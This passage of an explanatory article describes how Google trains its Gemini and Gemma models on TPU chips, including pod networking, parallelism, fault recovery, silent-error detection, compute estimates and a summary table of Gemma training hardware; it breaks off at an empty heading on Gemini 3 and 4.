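# Google's TPUs as the training platform for Gemini models

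## What TPUs are and how thousands of them train one model

Gemini is Google's main family of AI models, introduced in December 2023. Google trains the models on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips that it designs for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most other AI developers have relied on graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, in small steps until the model predicts its training data well. A large model does not fit in the memory of any single chip, and one chip would take far too long to train it, so thousands of chips share the work of every step.

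### The chip

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. TPU v4, which Google put into service in 2020, has eight units that do this, each with a 128 by 128 array of multipliers. Each of the 131,072 multipliers performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. At 1.05 billion cycles a second, this gives a peak of 275 trillion operations a second, or 275 teraflops.

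A GPU also contains matrix units, but it has much more hardware around them for general computing. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) compares Google's chip with Nvidia's A100, a GPU from the same year and manufacturing generation. The A100 has 108 processors that each run 32 threads (separate streams of instructions), while TPU v4 has two processors with one thread each. The A100's threads need about a hundred times as much fast local storage as the TPU sets aside. The A100's matrix arrays are also only four by four, so it uses each number it fetches in four multiplications, compared with 128 on TPU v4.

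The A100 has a higher peak speed than TPU v4, at 312 teraflops. But in systems of roughly 4,000 chips, TPU v4 was 1.15 times as fast as the A100 on one standard training benchmark and 1.67 times as fast on another. In smaller tests, the A100 drew 1.3 to 1.9 times as much power. Google made these comparisons itself and left out the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022, because its engineers regarded that chip as the rival of a later TPU.

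Google built its own chips because the neural networks that had come to rank its search results and choose its advertisements needed so much matrix arithmetic. A processor specialised for this arithmetic does more of it per watt than a general-purpose one. The first TPU, in use by 2016, could only run already-trained networks. TPU v2 could also train them from 2017, and by 2022 Google did over 90% of all its training on TPUs.

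### From chip to pod

In Google's TPU v4 system, four chips share one host computer, and sixteen hosts fit in a rack. Electrical cables link the rack's 64 chips into a cube, four chips long in each direction. Sixty-four such cubes form a pod of 4,096 chips, with a combined peak of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion operations a second).

Optical links connect the cubes, with 16 on each face and 96 per cube. Links from opposite faces run in pairs to the same optical switch, so a pod needs 48 switches, each with 128 working ports, two for every cube. When the whole pod works as one machine, the chips form a 3D torus, a 16×16×16 grid whose edges wrap around so that a chip on the far right has a direct link to its counterpart on the far left. Every chip has six neighbours, and a message between the two most distant chips takes 24 hops, compared with 45 in a grid without the wraparound.

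The switches contain tiny mirrors that steer light from one fibre to another. Jouppi and colleagues report that the mirrors switch in milliseconds. *Gemini* (2023) reports that rearranging cubes into a new torus takes around ten seconds, which presumably includes the time for the software to run and the links to start up, as well as for the mirrors to move.

This flexibility matters most when something breaks. In the older TPU v3 pods the wiring was fixed, so a job for 256 chips had to wait for 256 idle, working chips that were next to one another. A v4 job can use any healthy cubes in the pod. According to *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024), Google's scheduling software picks the cubes, a second program sets the mirrors, and every machine runs a short health check before training starts. If a host fails later, the scheduler replaces its cube with a spare. The switches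 and other optical parts account for less than 5% of a pod's cost.

TPU v5e has a simpler layout. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* (2024) reports that v5e pods hold 256 chips in a 2D torus of 16 by 16, so each chip has four neighbours. The network capacity between the two halves of a 2D torus grows only with the square root of the number of chips, more slowly than in a 3D torus, so the 2D layout is better suited to small pods. Large jobs then have to span many pods. A job on 4,096 chips can fit inside one v4 pod but needs sixteen v5e pods. Google Cloud has run a single language-model training job on more than 37,888 v5e chips, which means at least 149 pods connected by the ordinary datacenter network.

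### One training step

Memory is the first constraint. Yoo, Perlin and colleagues at the AI company Cohere calculated in *Scalable Training of Language Models using JAX pjit and TPUv4* (2022) that a model with 6.7 billion parameters takes up 25 gibibytes before training begins. A TPU v4 chip has 32 gibibytes of memory, and training also needs space for intermediate results and for the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps on each weight. At the same size per parameter, the weights alone of a model with 540 billion parameters would fill 63 chips.

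Engineers therefore combine two ways of dividing the work. In model parallelism, one copy of the model is spread over many chips, each of which holds a piece of every layer. In data parallelism, several complete copies of the model train on different examples and pool their results. A large run typically uses model parallelism inside each pod and data parallelism between pods, often with some data parallelism inside each pod too.

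A step begins when each pod receives its own share of a batch of training text. The chips in the pod multiply the incoming data by their pieces of the first layer, then exchange partial results, because the next layer needs the complete output. They repeat this for each layer until the model has made its predictions. A second pass runs backward through the layers and computes the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The pods then add their gradients together, and every copy of the model makes the same update. Because training is synchronous, no pod moves on until the sum is complete, so one slow chip delays all the others.

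Chips that share a layer must exchange data after most layers, many times in every step, and they can do little until the data arrives. That traffic should go over the inter-chip links, which on TPU v4 each carry 50 gigabytes a second in each direction. The pods need to combine their gradients only once per step, which the slower datacenter network can handle.

Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues (2022), in *Pathways*, measured how much crossing that slower network slows training. They trained a model of 136 billion parameters on two groups of 1,024 TPU cores. Each group first added up its gradients over its own fast links, and then the groups exchanged 1,030 gigabytes. Training ran at about 97% of the speed of a single group twice the size. This is a small loss, though the test involved only two groups.

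### The software

Researchers write the model in JAX, a Python library for numerical computing. A compiler called XLA turns their code into instructions for the chip, and a part of XLA called GSPMD divides the computation among thousands of chips.

*GSPMD* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) lets a researcher write a program as if for one giant device. The researcher arranges the chips in a logical grid and adds a few annotations, for instance to split the examples along the grid's first axis (data parallelism) and the columns of a weight matrix along its second (model parallelism). GSPMD then determines how to divide everything else and inserts the necessary communication. The researcher can try a different division by changing only the annotations. The compiler produces one program that all the chips run, because compiling a separate program for each of several thousand chips would take far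 too long. Xu and colleagues reached 50% to 62% of peak speed on up to 2,048 TPU v3 cores, with models of up to a trillion parameters.

In 2022, JAX alone could not run a program across more than one pod. It ran a copy of the program on every host, and on TPUs those copies could exchange data only over the inter-chip links within a pod. Pathways, a single-controller system, removed that limit. One program directs every chip in the run and sends data over the datacenter network as well as the inter-chip links.

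Central control adds delay because commands have to cross a network that is typically ten times slower than the connection inside a host machine. Barham and colleagues got around this by sending commands before the previous computation had finished, which works because the size of each result is predictable. On four language models of 270 million to 11 billion parameters, Pathways matched the speed of JAX exactly. The overhead showed only with very small computations. Central control also prevents a kind of deadlock. A TPU runs one computation at a time and cannot interrupt it, so two jobs queued in different orders on different chips could wait for each other forever.

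### Why failures are routine

Synchronous training needs every chip working at once, so a single chip failure would stop the whole run. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip fails once in five years, or 43,830 hours. A pod of 4,096 chips would then have a failure about every 10.7 hours, and a run on eight pods would have one about every 1.3 hours.

Google's measured failure rates are somewhat lower. Zu and colleagues found that 0.08% of the host machines in an average v4 pod fail each day. With 1,024 hosts per pod, a host fails roughly every 29 hours in one pod, or every 3.7 hours across eight. Optical switches fail much less often, about once every seven weeks per pod, but a single failure can affect every cube. Most jobs therefore let the network route around a failed switch, which slowed the workloads Google tested by 0.5% to 8.6%.

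The standard protection against failures is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. After a failure, the job restarts from the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since. Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every half hour and needs five minutes to restart. An average failure then loses about 20 minutes, 15 of work and five of waiting. This routine is adequate for one pod, where a failure every 10.7 hours means losing 3% of the run's time. With eight pods, a failure every 1.3 hours means losing more than a fifth.

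Goodput measures this loss. The Gemini team defines it as the time a job spends computing useful new steps, divided by the total elapsed time. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025), also from Google, instead multiplies three ratios: how much of the time a job has all its chips, how much of that time produces progress that a checkpoint preserves, and how close the program then comes to its ideal speed. Goodput figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable. Goodput also differs from utilisation, which is the share of the chips' peak speed that a program achieves. By the Gemini team's definition, a job that never stops can have a goodput near 100% and still use only half of what its chips could deliver.

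Some hardware faults, known as silent data corruption, produce a wrong result without raising an error or stopping the job. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) traces such errors in large systems to defects in individual devices, which may appear only at certain temperatures or loads. In data-parallel training, the damage can spread because a wrong gradient from one chip enters the sum used to update every copy of the model. The size of the initial error does not reliably predict the harm. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage.

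A model may also train quite well despite a fault, which makes the fault harder to notice. Yoo and colleagues had this problem with software bugs. Their networks still performed well, only slightly worse than they should have. One way to catch a faulty chip is deterministic replay, in which engineers rerun the same step under identical conditions and check whether the result differs.

### PaLM, the starting point

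Google had most of this system working before Gemini. In April 2022 it announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) reports that training used 6,144 chips in two TPU v4 pods, the largest TPU system used for training up to that time. Pathways coordinated the run, using data parallelism between the two pods and both data and model parallelism within each.

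PaLM's chips, if split evenly between two pods, took up 3,072 of the 4,096 in each. Jouppi and colleagues note that a job of 3,072 chips is much easier to schedule than one of 4,096, because a job that fills the pod leaves no spare cubes to replace broken ones.

PaLM's training run sustained 57.8% of its chips' peak speed, or just under one exaflop, for 50 days. At the failure rate that Zu and colleagues measured, its 1,536 host machines would have had about 60 failures in that time. Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, also used data parallelism between pods, but its pods were in several datacenters.

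## Gemini 1.0 and 1.5: training across several datacenters

Google released Gemini 1.0 in three sizes. Ultra was the largest, Pro was a cheaper, faster model for general use, and Nano was small enough to run on a user's device. According to *Gemini*, Google's technical report on these models, the company trained them on TPU v4 and v5e chips, "depending on their sizes and configuration". Google trained Ultra on a large fleet of v4 chips in more than one datacenter. Pro's pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw data, finished within weeks and used a fraction of Ultra's resources. The two Nano models, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, learned partly from the outputs of larger Gemini models.

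Google has not said which models used v5e, but they were presumably the smaller ones. v5e was probably too new for Google to have had enough of it for Ultra. DCD, a datacenter news site, pointed out that v5e gives 2.3 times as much training per dollar as v4, by Google's own figures.

### One model in several places

PaLM 2, Google's previous flagship model, trained in a single facility. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told DCD that Gemini Ultra's training ran "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". He said it was easier to assemble a large group of chips from several sites because space and power were limited, and that this gave the run some protection if one site lost power. He would not say how many sites there were.

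Google divided the work as it had for PaLM, with model parallelism inside each pod and data parallelism between pods. The main traffic between datacenters was therefore the gradients, which the pods added together once per step. Distance between pods can slow training but does not change the sum, so it does not change what the model learns.

Google has not disclosed how much data crossed between sites. In the two-group Pathways test of 2022, a model with 136 billion parameters exchanged 1,030 gigabytes per step, or about 7.6 gigabytes per billion parameters. At that ratio, a model the size of PaLM (540 billion parameters) would exchange about 4.1 terabytes per step. If a step took ten seconds, the network would carry about 410 gigabytes a second between the two groups. A single TPU v4 can send 300 gigabytes a second over its six inter-chip links, so this is very little traffic for thousands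 of chips.

Network delay matters less than capacity, because a signal takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, while a training step in a run of this size typically lasts seconds. *Gemini* describes the network's delays and capacity as sufficient for synchronous training, but does not report the distances between datacenters or how much communication slowed training.

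The compiler hides much of the remaining delay by sending data while the chips are still computing. The backward pass starts at the model's last layer, so the gradients for that layer are ready first and can cross the network while the chips work on earlier layers. If the last transfer finishes soon after the last calculation, the chips hardly wait. MegaScale, a part of Google's XLA compiler, planned these transfers before the run began, so the length of a step varied very little.

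### Spare cubes and copies in memory

The Gemini team minimized planned interruptions, such as the scheduler moving a job to make room for another, but could not avoid hardware faults. It therefore left a few of the 64 cubes in each pod out of the run. Some were hot standbys, switched on and ready to replace a cube that failed. Holding cubes back also let technicians service each pod a little at a time while training continued.

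Spare cubes help large jobs more than small ones. Zu and colleagues found that a v4 pod could reliably supply jobs of up to about 50 cubes, or 3,200 chips. Beyond that size, availability fell because some machines or links in the pod were likely to be faulty at any moment.

A standby cube can replace broken hardware, but the new chips still need the model's current weights. On Google's v4 pods, they usually load them from a checkpoint in storage. When monitoring software detects a fault, it notifies the job, which saves a new checkpoint if it can. According to *Gemini*, relying on stored checkpoints could not have kept goodput high at Ultra's scale.

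A rough calculation supports that. Google has not disclosed how many chips Ultra used, but *Compute-intensive models*, a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, lists an estimate of 57,000, or about fourteen full pods. At the failure rate that Zu and colleagues measured, one of the host machines in fourteen pods would fail about every 2.1 hours. With half-hourly checkpoints and five-minute restarts, as in the earlier example, the run would lose 16% of its time.

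For Gemini, Google instead kept redundant copies of the model's state in memory and recovered from an intact one. Data parallelism already provides such copies, since all the pods hold the same weights after each update. When a cube fails, its replacement can fetch the missing state from a healthy pod, and the run can continue from roughly the last completed step. This avoids most of the repeated work and the wait for a very large file to load from storage.

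*Gemini* does not describe the procedure in that much detail or mention whether Google still saved ordinary checkpoints as a fallback. Google probably did, because copies in memory would not survive a fault that stopped every pod at once. Spreading the pods over several sites makes such a fault less likely, which fits Kurian's remark about power. But if one site went offline, a synchronous run would still halt until that site's pods came back or engineers rearranged the job to run without them.

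Goodput for the largest training job rose from 85% to 97%. A run that needs 100 days of useful computation takes about 118 days at 85% and 103 days at 97%, so the improvement saves roughly two weeks. If host failures came every 2.1 hours and caused all of the remaining lost time, each failure would waste less than four minutes.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the copies in memory. Google attributes it to faster recovery than with PaLM and PaLM 2, but does not say whether the 85% refers to those earlier runs or to an earlier state of the Gemini job. Standby cubes and fewer planned interruptions would have helped too.

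Goodput measures a job's time, so it also leaves out the chips held on standby outside the job. If Google held back four cubes in each pod, 6% of the chips would do no training, and a goodput of 97% would mean that about 91% of the fleet's total chip time went into useful steps. The standbys may well be worth that lost chip time.

### Catching silent errors

The Gemini team expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two, which would mean seven to fourteen incidents in a 100-day run. Standby cubes and copies in memory don't help until someone notices the error, and by then the faulty chip may have affected every copy of the model.

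To find such chips, Google relied on deterministic replay. Replaying a step exactly is difficult because computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In many large systems, the order depends on which message arrives first. Two correct runs of the same step can then disagree, which makes a small hardware error hard to tell apart from normal variation. Google made its training system fully deterministic, so any difference between runs points to a fault.

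Engineers can then repeat parts of the step on other machines to find which machine made the error. Repeating them on the same machine might not reveal it, because a chip with a permanent defect may make the same mistake every time. Google has not explained how it decided which steps to replay. Replaying all of them would have doubled the computation needed for training.

Google also ran scanning programs on idle machines to find bad chips before a job used them, and kept hot standbys to replace suspect hardware. Some defects depend on temperature or load, so a machine could pass its test while idle and still fail in training.

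Determinism also helped with ordinary debugging. When something went wrong during the development leading up to Ultra, engineers could reproduce the problem and find out whether hardware had caused it. *Gemini* calls this "a crucial ingredient towards stable training". Google has not published how many silent errors it found in the final run.

The cause of the hardware faults is also uncertain. The launch-day version of *Gemini* attributed machine failures to "external factors such as cosmic rays", but Google later removed those words. DCD noticed the change and asked Google why. It also cited an estimate by Andrew Keller, who researches radiation in semiconductors, that radiation would cause silent corruption among 100,000 reprogrammable chips in a Denver datacenter once every half day to eleven days. Google's expected rate partly overlaps that range, but TPUs are a different kind of chip,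 and nobody outside Google knows how sensitive they are to radiation.

### How much computing Ultra needed

*Gemini* does not disclose how many parameters Ultra has, how many chips trained it, how long the run lasted or how much computation it took. Outsiders have had to estimate all of these figures.

Epoch AI estimates that training Ultra took 5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), about 2.4 times its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. It based the Ultra estimate on a combination of hardware evidence and benchmark scores.

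The hardware method in Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation. Large runs typically reach 30% to 50% of peak speed. At 40%, 57,000 TPU v4 chips would perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and would need 92 days to reach Epoch's total. They would need 74 days at 50% and 123 days at 30%. These durations are plausible, but they cannot confirm the estimate, because Google has published neither the number of chips nor the number of days.

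For the benchmark method, Epoch AI takes models whose training compute is known and, for each benchmark, fits a curve relating their scores to their compute. It then reads off the compute that matches the score of the model being estimated, and uses the median over all benchmarks as its estimate. Epoch tested the method on models with known compute that it had left out of the fit. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

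Epoch AI labels its Ultra estimate "Low-precision" on one page and "Speculative" in *Compute-intensive models*, where it also mentions "guesstimates about the hardware setup". It defines a speculative value as one that it is 90% confident is within a factor of 31 of the true value. For Ultra, that would mean a range of 1.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations.

Both ends of that range are very unlikely. The lower end is less than PaLM needed, although Google describes Ultra as a significant step up in scale from PaLM's successor. To reach the upper end, 57,000 chips would have had to run at peak speed for more than three years. An error of a factor of two or three in either direction seems more realistic.

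*Gemini* reports that the team chose the amount of training data for its largest models with a published scaling rule, often summarised as 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The computation needed to train a conventional model is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If Ultra had a conventional design and the team kept close to 20 tokens per parameter, Epoch's estimate implies a model of about 650 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens.

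Cost estimates are even less certain. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, put Ultra's final training run at $30 million, compared with $40 million for GPT-4. The estimate covers energy and the value the hardware lost during the run, but not staff or earlier experiments. Google does not sell TPUs, so the researchers had to estimate a price. They calculated that a TPU v4 cost about $2,200 to manufacture and that a GPU of equal performance would have sold for about $12,100, and used a figure between the two, about $5,200. They warn that their cost estimates for models trained on TPUs may be wrong by a factor of five.

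Cottier and colleagues also estimated that Ultra's chips and the equipment around them needed about 35 megawatts of power capacity, more than any other model they examined. That estimate depends on an unconfirmed chip count, but it helps explain Kurian's point about power.

### Gemini 1.5

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, two months after Gemini 1.0, and the hardware had changed little. Gradient Flow's *Gemini 1.5 Technical Report*, a summary of Google's paper on the models, reports that Google trained the models on multiple 4,096-chip TPU v4 pods in various datacenters.

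The larger change was Gemini 1.5 Pro's mixture-of-experts design, in which the network contains many smaller "expert" networks and each piece of input activates only a few of them. A model can then have many parameters without using all of them in every calculation. This saves arithmetic more than memory, because the chips still have to hold all the experts. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash has a conventional design and learned from Pro's outputs.

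Google also lengthened the context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once. Gemini 1.0 could handle 32,000 tokens. In *Our next-generation model*, Pichai and Hassabis announced that 1.5 Pro could handle up to a million. They also wrote that it matched Ultra's quality "while using less compute", but did not say how much less.

Epoch AI estimates 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations for 1.5 Pro, about a third of its figure for Ultra. This offers only limited independent support for Google's statement. Epoch based its 1.5 Pro estimate on benchmark scores alone, and by Google's account the two models scored about equally well, so benchmarks alone should give similar compute for both. Much of the gap probably comes from the hardware evidence that Epoch included for Ultra but did not have for 1.5 Pro.

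## Gemini 2.0, Gemini 2.5 and the Gemma models

Google released the first Gemini 2.0 model in December 2024 and Gemini 2.5 the following year. By then it had two newer chips, TPU v5p and Trillium (v6e). Google's public statements appear to conflict over which of them it used to train Gemini 2.0.

### Which chip trained Gemini 2.0

In *Announcing the general availability of Trillium, our sixth-generation TPU*, Google Cloud vice president Lohmeyer (2024) wrote that Google "used Trillium TPUs to train the new Gemini 2.0". About half a year later, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, described "this model family" as the first trained on TPU v5p. Its introduction defines the family as 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. The section on training hardware does not mention Trillium.

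Neither statement rules out the other chip, so Google may have used both. It could have pre-trained the 2.0 models on v5p and used Trillium for post-training, when a model learns to follow instructions and reason. Or it could have trained different models on different chips. The report's list omits 2.0 Pro, for example, a larger model released experimentally in February 2025.

"This model family" in the hardware section could also mean Gemini 2.5 alone. That section describes a single training run without naming the model, and the passages around it are mostly about 2.5. In that case, Gemini 2.0 would have been trained on Trillium and Gemini 2.5 on v5p, even though v5p is the older chip.

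The Gemini team presumably used "first" to mean the first Gemini family. Google had already trained a model on v5p by August 2024, according to *Gemma 2* (2024), a report on one generation of Gemma, the company's family of smaller models that anyone can download.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) leaves Trillium out of its history of training chips and describes it in a footnote as focused on inference, the running of trained models. The footnote is a weak reason to doubt Lohmeyer, because Google later pre-trained four of the five Gemma 4 models on Trillium. Gemini 2.0 probably used both chips, though public sources do not establish what each was used for. Both are TPUs, so this uncertainty does not affect Google's statements that Gemini uses only TPUs.

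### TPU v5p and Trillium

TPU v5p is the successor to v4 for very large pods. Each chip has a peak speed of 459 teraflops, 1.7 times that of v4, and 96 gibibytes of memory, three times as much. Its inter-chip links are twice as fast. At the ratio used earlier, the weights of a model with 540 billion parameters would fill 63 v4 chips but fit on 21 v5p chips. A v5p pod contains 8,960 chips, or 140 cubes, in a 3D torus and has a combined peak of 4.1 exaflops, compared with 1.1 for a v4 pod.

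Trillium follows the smaller v5e design, with 256 chips per pod. One v5p pod has as many chips as 35 Trillium pods, so a large Trillium job relies much more on the datacenter network. Lohmeyer reports that each Trillium chip has 4.7 times the peak speed of a v5e chip and twice the memory and inter-chip bandwidth.

Google tested how well Trillium scaled over the slower network by training a 175-billion-parameter model on increasing numbers of pods. Relative to four pods, 12 pods delivered 99% of the ideal speed-up and 24 pods (6,144 chips) delivered 94%. Relative to one pod, 24 pods delivered over 90%. Google also found that Trillium did up to 2.5 times as much training per dollar as v5p on large language models. That comparison presumably uses cloud customers' prices, which may differ from what the chips cost the Gemini team.

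### Training through failures

*Gemini 2.5* describes a run that used synchronous data-parallel training on multiple v5p pods in multiple datacenters. Google does not give the number of pods. Two pods would contain 17,920 chips, and four would have slightly more peak speed than the 57,000 v4 chips in Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra.

Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, more often than the failure rates from v4 would suggest. A v5p pod has 2,240 host machines, and at the rate Zu and colleagues measured for v4, one host would fail about every 13 hours. Two failures an hour would require about 27 pods, or 240,000 chips. Google may have used that many, but it seems more likely that v5p systems failed more often than v4 systems, or that the Gemini team counted faults in chips and links as well as hosts.

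At several failures an hour, even a short stop after each one adds up to a lot of lost training time. Without the new system, the job had to wait ten minutes or more for the scheduler to find healthy machines. Google made training elastic, so the run can continue on fewer chips. When hardware fails, the system drops the affected slice and reconfigures the job to run on the remaining slices, which takes tens of seconds. Training then continues at about 97% of its normal throughput until the failed slice recovers.

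Data parallelism makes this practical because the remaining slices still hold complete copies of the model. If speed falls in proportion to the number of chips, the 97% figure suggests that a slice contained roughly 3% of the run's chips. *Gemini 2.5* does not explain whether the remaining slices take over the missing slice's training examples or process a smaller batch.

Suppose three failures occur every hour. If each stops the job for ten minutes, the run loses 30 minutes of every hour. With elasticity, the run loses 1.5 minutes to three 30-second reconfigurations. If each slice then takes ten minutes to recover, the job runs at 97% of normal speed for about half of the hour, losing the equivalent of another 0.9 minutes. The total loss is 2.4 minutes, or 4% of the hour instead of 50%.

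The Gemini team mentions "rare tail cases" in which elasticity failed, which altogether took about as much time as all the successful reconfigurations. The team does not describe these cases, but a fault that affects many slices at once, for example, might leave too little of the job intact.

### Finding corrupted steps faster

The other main change concerned silent data corruption. On earlier large runs, engineers could take many hours to find the machine responsible. Training stopped while they looked, and they then had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupt.

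In the Gemini 2.5 run, the system monitored the training metrics and immediately repeated any step that looked suspicious. During each attempt, every chip produced checksums, which are short numbers calculated from larger blocks of data. Because training was deterministic, a healthy chip should produce the same checksums both times, so a mismatch showed where the error began without a comparison of the full data. The system usually identified a chip with intermittent errors within a few minutes and removed it from the job.

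Pathways made both changes relatively simple to build because its single controller already tracked the whole run. The controller could collect metrics from all the chips, trigger a replay and drop a slice.

The system replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed hardware corruption, or about 1.5 corrupted steps in every 10,000. The other 94% of replays were false alarms, but repeating one step in 400 does much less harm than letting a faulty chip keep contributing to the model.

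If each step took ten seconds, again for illustration, the run would have had about 1.3 confirmed corruptions a day. The Gemini 1.0 team expected silent corruption to affect training only every week or two. The newer chips were not necessarily worse, because the Gemini 2.5 run may have been larger, its checks were more sensitive, and one bad chip can corrupt several steps before the system removes it.

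The true number of corrupted steps was probably higher than the count. The system replayed only steps with suspicious metrics, so it would have missed an error that barely changed the metrics. As with the Gemini 1.0 checks, a replay on the same chip could also miss a permanent defect.

Google's later experience supports this concern. Ironwood, the chip generation after Trillium, has a circuit that repeats a random sample of calculations in idle moments. Jouppi and colleagues report that this circuit has consistently found defective chips that every other screening method missed. The circuit checks the vector unit, which handles operations other than matrix multiplication, while a separate self-test covers the matrix units.

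### How much of the time was useful

The Gemini 2.5 run spent 93.4% of its time on TPU computation. Roughly half of the remaining 6.6% went to elastic reconfigurations, and the rest to cases where elasticity failed. A loss of 3.3% is about two minutes an hour, enough for four 30-second reconfigurations, which fits the other figures well.

About 4.5% of the computed steps were replays, or rollbacks in which researchers returned the model to an earlier state to fix a training problem. The other 95.5% were new steps. Since computation took up 93.4% of the elapsed time, new steps accounted for about 89% of it.

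The 93.4% figure for Gemini 2.5 includes repeated steps, while the Gemini 1.0 team's definition of goodput counts only useful new ones. Comparing it with the 97% goodput of Gemini 1.0 is therefore not enough to conclude that Google's training had become less efficient. Jouppi and colleagues come close to such a comparison when they give Gemini 2.5 a goodput of 93% and describe the 97% as "a similar measure at a smaller scale".

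The 89% is closer to that definition but may still not be equivalent. Unlike hardware failures, rollbacks for model debugging are a choice researchers make when they dislike how the model is developing. The Gemini 1.0 report does not say whether its 97% counted such rollbacks as lost time. If it left them out, 93% would be the fairer figure for Gemini 2.5.

Elasticity further complicates the comparison. The rest of the job keeps computing when a slice is missing, so the 93.4% does not reflect the 3% drop in throughput. If a slice were missing half the time, the run would lose about another 1.5% of its normal output. Gemini 1.0 had a different uncounted overhead, the standby cubes that sat outside the job.

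The failure rates also differed. At several interruptions an hour, a system that lost ten minutes to each would have done far worse than 89%. The Gemini 2.5 run may therefore have handled each failure much better, despite its lower goodput.

### AlphaEvolve

Google has also used Gemini to speed up Gemini's own training. In the AlphaEvolve system, Gemini models write candidate programs, automated tests score them, and the best become the starting point for further attempts. Google DeepMind (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to a kernel (a small program that performs one frequently used operation on the chip) that multiplied large matrices in Gemini's architecture.

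A very large matrix does not fit in a chip's fast local memory, so the kernel has to divide the multiplication into pieces that do. Small pieces can require the chip to fetch the same data many times. The best division depends on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve found better ways to choose the division, which made the kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

If the kernel did the same work at 1.23 times its previous speed, it took 19% less time. A 1% saving overall then implies that the kernel had accounted for only about 5% of training time. Even so, a 1% saving on a 100-day run would free tens of thousands of chips for a day.

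AlphaEvolve also proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. VentureBeat reported that TPU designers had checked that the new version was correct, and Google DeepMind said that an upcoming chip would include it. Neither reported a measured gain for the circuit, so the 1% saving in training time remains the better evidence of AlphaEvolve's value to Gemini. According to a later summary on the technology site daily.dev, Google has since moved AlphaEvolve from trials to regular use, including on the circuits of its next generation of TPUs.

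### What the Gemma reports disclose

Google discloses much more about the hardware used to train Gemma. *Gemma*, *Gemma 2*, *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) give the TPU type and chip count for the pre-training of every model in the table. The Gemma 4 report does not give the number of training tokens.

| Generation | Model size (parameters) | TPU type | Chips | Training tokens |
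|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 2 billion | v5e | 512 | 3 trillion |
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | v5e | 4,096 | 6 trillion |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | v5e | 512 | 2 trillion |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | v4 | 4,096 | 8 trillion |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | v5p | 6,144 | 13 trillion |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | v5e | 512 | 2 trillion |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | v5e | 2,048 | 4 trillion |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | v4 | 6,144 | 12 trillion |
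| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | v5p | 6,144 | 14 trillion |
| Gemma 4 | 2.3 billion (effective) | Trillium | 4,096 | Not given |
| Gemma 4 | 4.5 billion (effective) | Trillium | 6,144 | Not given |
| Gemma 4 | 12 billion | v4 | 12,288 | Not given |
| Gemma 4 | 26 billion (3.8 billion active) | Trillium | 6,144 | Not given |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | Trillium | 10,240 | Not given |

The two smallest Gemma 4 models have 5 billion and 8 billion parameters in total, but Google labels them with a lower "effective" count that excludes some large lookup tables. The 26-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts.

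Google published the parameter and token counts for Gemma 2, so outsiders can calculate its training compute directly instead of inferring it from benchmarks. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the largest Gemma 2 model took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, a twenty-fourth of Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra. The run would have taken about three weeks on its 6,144 v5p chips at 40% of peak speed. It could have fitted inside a single v5p pod, whereas the Gemini 2.5 run needed at least two.

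For most of the smaller models, this calculation leaves out the computing power used by a larger "teacher" model. These smaller models learned by distillation, imitating the teacher's predictions. Google trained the largest Gemma 2 model without a teacher, so it is a better example.

The reports also show how Google divided the chips among copies of each model. For the largest Gemma 2 model, it split each copy over eight chips and ran 768 copies in parallel. For the largest Gemma 4 model, it ran 40 copies on 256 chips each, the size of a Trillium pod. Most likely, each copy ran on its own pod and the pods combined their gradients over the datacenter network. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* names Pathways, GSPMD and MegaScale as the software for this, as the earlier Gemini work did.

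Chip counts from different TPU generations are not directly comparable. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model used 12,288 chips, more than any other Gemma model, but they were v4 chips, and their combined peak speed equals that of only about 7,400 v5p chips. Google was evidently still using v4 for substantial training jobs long after it had newer hardware. The chips would fill three v4 pods, or take up 3,072 chips in each of four, a size that is much easier to schedule.

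Google also used elasticity for the larger Gemma 4 models. According to the report, the delay after an interruption was "a few seconds", compared with tens of seconds for Gemini 2.5. Smaller jobs may be quicker to rearrange, or Google may have improved the system.

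## Gemini 3, Gemini 4 and the claim of independence from Nvidia

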